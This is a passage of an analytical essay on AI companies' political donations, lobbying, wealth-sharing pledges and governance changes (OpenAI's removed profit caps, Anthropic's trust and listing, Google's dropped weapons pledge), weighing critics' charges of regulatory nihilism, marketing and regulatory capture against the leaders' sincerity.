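The largest sums have gone to super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future, a network opposed to what it considers cumbersome AI regulation, launched that August with $100 million. Its backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Brockman and his wife, Anna, each gave it $12.5 million, according to NOTUS. They gave another $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump. NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging* found that Brockman's largest previous federal donation was $2,700, in 2016.

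This was the Brockmans' own money, so it isn't proof of OpenAI's policy. But Brockman and Altman both signed the company's November statement on human control, and Goldman reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, is considered a force behind the network's efforts.

Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 and the same amount in July to Public First Action, a nonprofit that favours stricter rules. Neither donation can be used to elect candidates. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that Anthropic revealed the restriction on the first gift only after the publication asked whether it complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. By then many newspapers had reported that the money would pay for election campaigns, so Public First had seemed to have more to spend on elections than it did. The line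 between education and campaigning is also blurry. The group ran an advertisement saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer", which may legally count as education because it didn't tell anyone how to vote.

Amodei personally gave $1 million to the affiliated Public First super PAC in May, and that money can go to campaigns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Google and Altman each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration in January 2025.

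The two networks opposed each other in the New York Democratic congressional primary that Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, lost in June. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculates that they spent $50.7 million in all the primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores alone. Groups linked to Anthropic spent about $10 million supporting him, according to Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*.

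### Money for the remedies

In his June essay, Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for two Anthropic proposals, one on testing frontier models and one on job loss. He did not say how much. Anthropic announced its second gift to Public First Action a month later, and described model testing, civil penalties and chip export controls, but no measure to help people who lose their jobs.

The lobbying has a similar emphasis. Axios lists export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards among Anthropic's main subjects in the second quarter, and copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy among OpenAI's. Neither list includes wage insurance or public wealth funds, although both companies had just published papers about them. The lists are selective, so lobbyists may have raised other subjects.

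Anthropic's founders have promised far more than the company has. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that all of them had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions, which the company would match. A founder who owned 2% of a company worth $1 trillion would give away $16 billion of a $20 billion stake. By comparison, Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action equals about five hours of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, when it took in nearly $17 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic’s Q3 revenue surges 45% to nearly $17bn* (2026).

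If the founders keep this pledge, they will be much less rich but will still decide who gets the money. None of it has to go to displaced workers, and a founder who gives shares to a foundation he controls can still vote those shares. Anthropic's stock market listing in November makes the pledge easier to check, because directors and senior officers of listed American companies have to report gifts of shares within two business days. The public will be able to see when Amodei gives shares away, though the form does not have to name the recipient.

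OpenAI has been vaguer about its public wealth fund, and *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* names no contribution from the company. Altman's suggestion in July that leading companies each hand over 5% of their equity was a real advance. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts OpenAI's value at close to $1 trillion, which would make its share about $50 billion. But the plan depends on other companies joining and probably on Congress. OpenAI could put a smaller stake into a trust for the public without waiting for either.

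Hassabis has proposed no payment or fund, so Google has no promise of his to keep on this point.

### Limits on their own power

OpenAI once had a rule that would have shared extreme wealth automatically. From 2019 it capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the first investors, and anything above the caps belonged to its nonprofit parent. On 28 October 2025 it removed the caps. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26% in the company, then worth some $130 billion, and the right to appoint the company's board. The foundation will get more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

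The foundation also committed $25 billion to health research and protecting society from the dangers of AI, more than any other sum the three companies have committed to a public purpose. But the caps would have mattered most in the future Altman predicts, where AI creates unimaginable wealth. The nonprofit would have received all profit above the caps, whereas a 26% owner receives about a quarter. OpenAI argued that it couldn't raise enough capital under the old rules, and a quarter of a much larger company may be worth more than all the profit above the caps at a small one. Another reason the foundation is a weak check on the company is that nearly the same people sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect.

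Anthropic has its Long-Term Benefit Trust, but since the listing it also has public shareholders who may lose money if it slows down. Amodei announced the delay to its next model 11 days after the shares began trading, which is modest evidence that shareholders don't yet decide how fast the company moves.

In February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Whatever his say over lobbying, Hassabis co-signed the post that announced the new principles and argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

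### The charge of "regulatory nihilism"

On the day OpenAI published its April 2026 paper, Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, called it "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He argued that wealth funds and a new tax system are enormous political projects that won't happen just because somebody lists them, and that a company that proposes them without working for them can appear responsible while nothing constrains it. He wanted the industry to redirect its political money and lobbying skill to these policies.

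Other readers were kinder. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, called OpenAI the most interested party in the debate but thought the paper deserved serious attention because most governments still treat AI as a technology problem. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, gave OpenAI credit for putting the ideas on paper, although she had heard them all in Senate meetings in 2023 and 2024. Calvin thought the paper was a real improvement, especially on auditing and incident reporting, and hoped OpenAI's executives would stop attacking politicians who wanted the same things.

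Leading the Future kept opposing Bores for more than two months after the paper came out, until he lost. That supports Leicht's charge, though the money came from OpenAI's president and investors rather than the company itself. The later offer of equity counts against the charge, because a company that only wanted cover would not have needed to name a percentage. The charge fits OpenAI's conduct in the spring better than its conduct since July, but it will remain plausible until the company puts political effort into a specific bill to help displaced workers.

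### The charges of marketing and shutting out rivals

Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* says that the people warning most loudly about superintelligence are the ones building it, and calls their warnings "politics masked as predictions". Quartz allows that Amodei's January essay may be sincere but calls its timing "marketing-grade", because Anthropic updated Claude the same day. The shared date proves little, since AI companies release updates so often. A stronger reason to see the warnings as marketing is that employers who read about mass job loss also learn how much they could save.

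Amodei rejects the idea that AI needs "better marketing". He writes that people are worried because the risks are real, and that he warned about jobs to give governments and companies time to prepare. This answers colleagues who want him to be more cheerful, but not critics who think his warnings help sell the product. He could reply to those critics that Anthropic publishes research in which its own economists find little effect on employment so far, which doesn't help sell AI as a replacement for workers.

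The other charge is that Anthropic wants regulation because it hurts competitors. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told the New York Post, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had accused the company of the same strategy in October 2025.

The transparency laws are poor evidence that Anthropic supports regulation to protect itself from competitors. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so Anthropic has to comply while most start-ups don't. Compulsory testing could protect Anthropic more. If testing a model cost $10 million, Anthropic could easily afford it, but a small company training its first very large model might give up. Anthropic also wants tighter chip controls and action against "distillation", in which a rival trains its model on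 another model's answers. Those policies would directly hurt competitors, especially Chinese ones, whether or not they improved security. But a policy that benefits Anthropic can still be right, just as strict aircraft inspections can be right even though they benefit manufacturers with good safety records.

### Choices made without public consent

*The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (Torres, 2026) objects that AI companies talk about respecting democracy while deploying very dangerous technology without public consent. Common Dreams applies the objection to work and political power, which the companies could reorganise even though they are not democratic institutions.

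The companies can reply that their customers choose to use AI and that voters can elect people to regulate it. But an employer who buys an AI system doesn't consent on behalf of the clerk who loses a job. Voting is a better answer, provided the industry doesn't dominate elections. Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million in donations from AI developers, executives and investors to political groups before the 2026 midterms, and argues that such sums drown out everyone else.

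The election results suggest that voters still have a good deal of power. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, and campaign finance experts told him the industry had realised how unpopular it was. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. AI may have had little to do with those defeats, since Democrats won both houses of Congress that year, but the super PACs' money did not prevent them.

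Amodei calls public concern "democratic accountability working as it should", but the public has less power if it can only hold a company accountable after a release than if the company needs its consent first. The testing that he and Hassabis propose would let public authorities stop a model that helps to make biological weapons. Neither proposal gives the public a say over a safe, obedient model that could replace a million office workers.

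### Sincerity and soundness

Whether a leader means what he says is a different question from whether he is right. Amodei's motives don't make his argument that democracy depends on people's economic leverage any stronger or weaker, because readers can check it against history and economics. Sincerity matters more when readers have to take a leader's word for something, such as what an unreleased model can do or how fast the next one will improve.

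Conduct is good evidence of sincerity when it requires sacrifice, is hard to reverse and has no value as advertising. A leader would meet this test by giving up voting control, or by supporting a binding law that cost his company more than its rivals. Giving money to displaced workers on a published schedule would also count. His sincerity would be in doubt if his company's lobbyists privately opposed what he had endorsed in an essay, or if he kept postponing a promise he had the means to keep. An essay or a pledge with no deadline is weak evidence either way.

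By this standard, Anthropic's support for state laws is moderately good evidence that Amodei takes the safety risks seriously. There is much less evidence about his commitment to the economic remedies. The evidence on Altman is more mixed, because OpenAI gave up its profit caps and later offered equity. Hassabis has proposed one specific plan, a standards body. Alphabet's next federal lobbying report, due by 20 January 2027, could show whether its lobbyists have worked on AI standards, but not which side they took.
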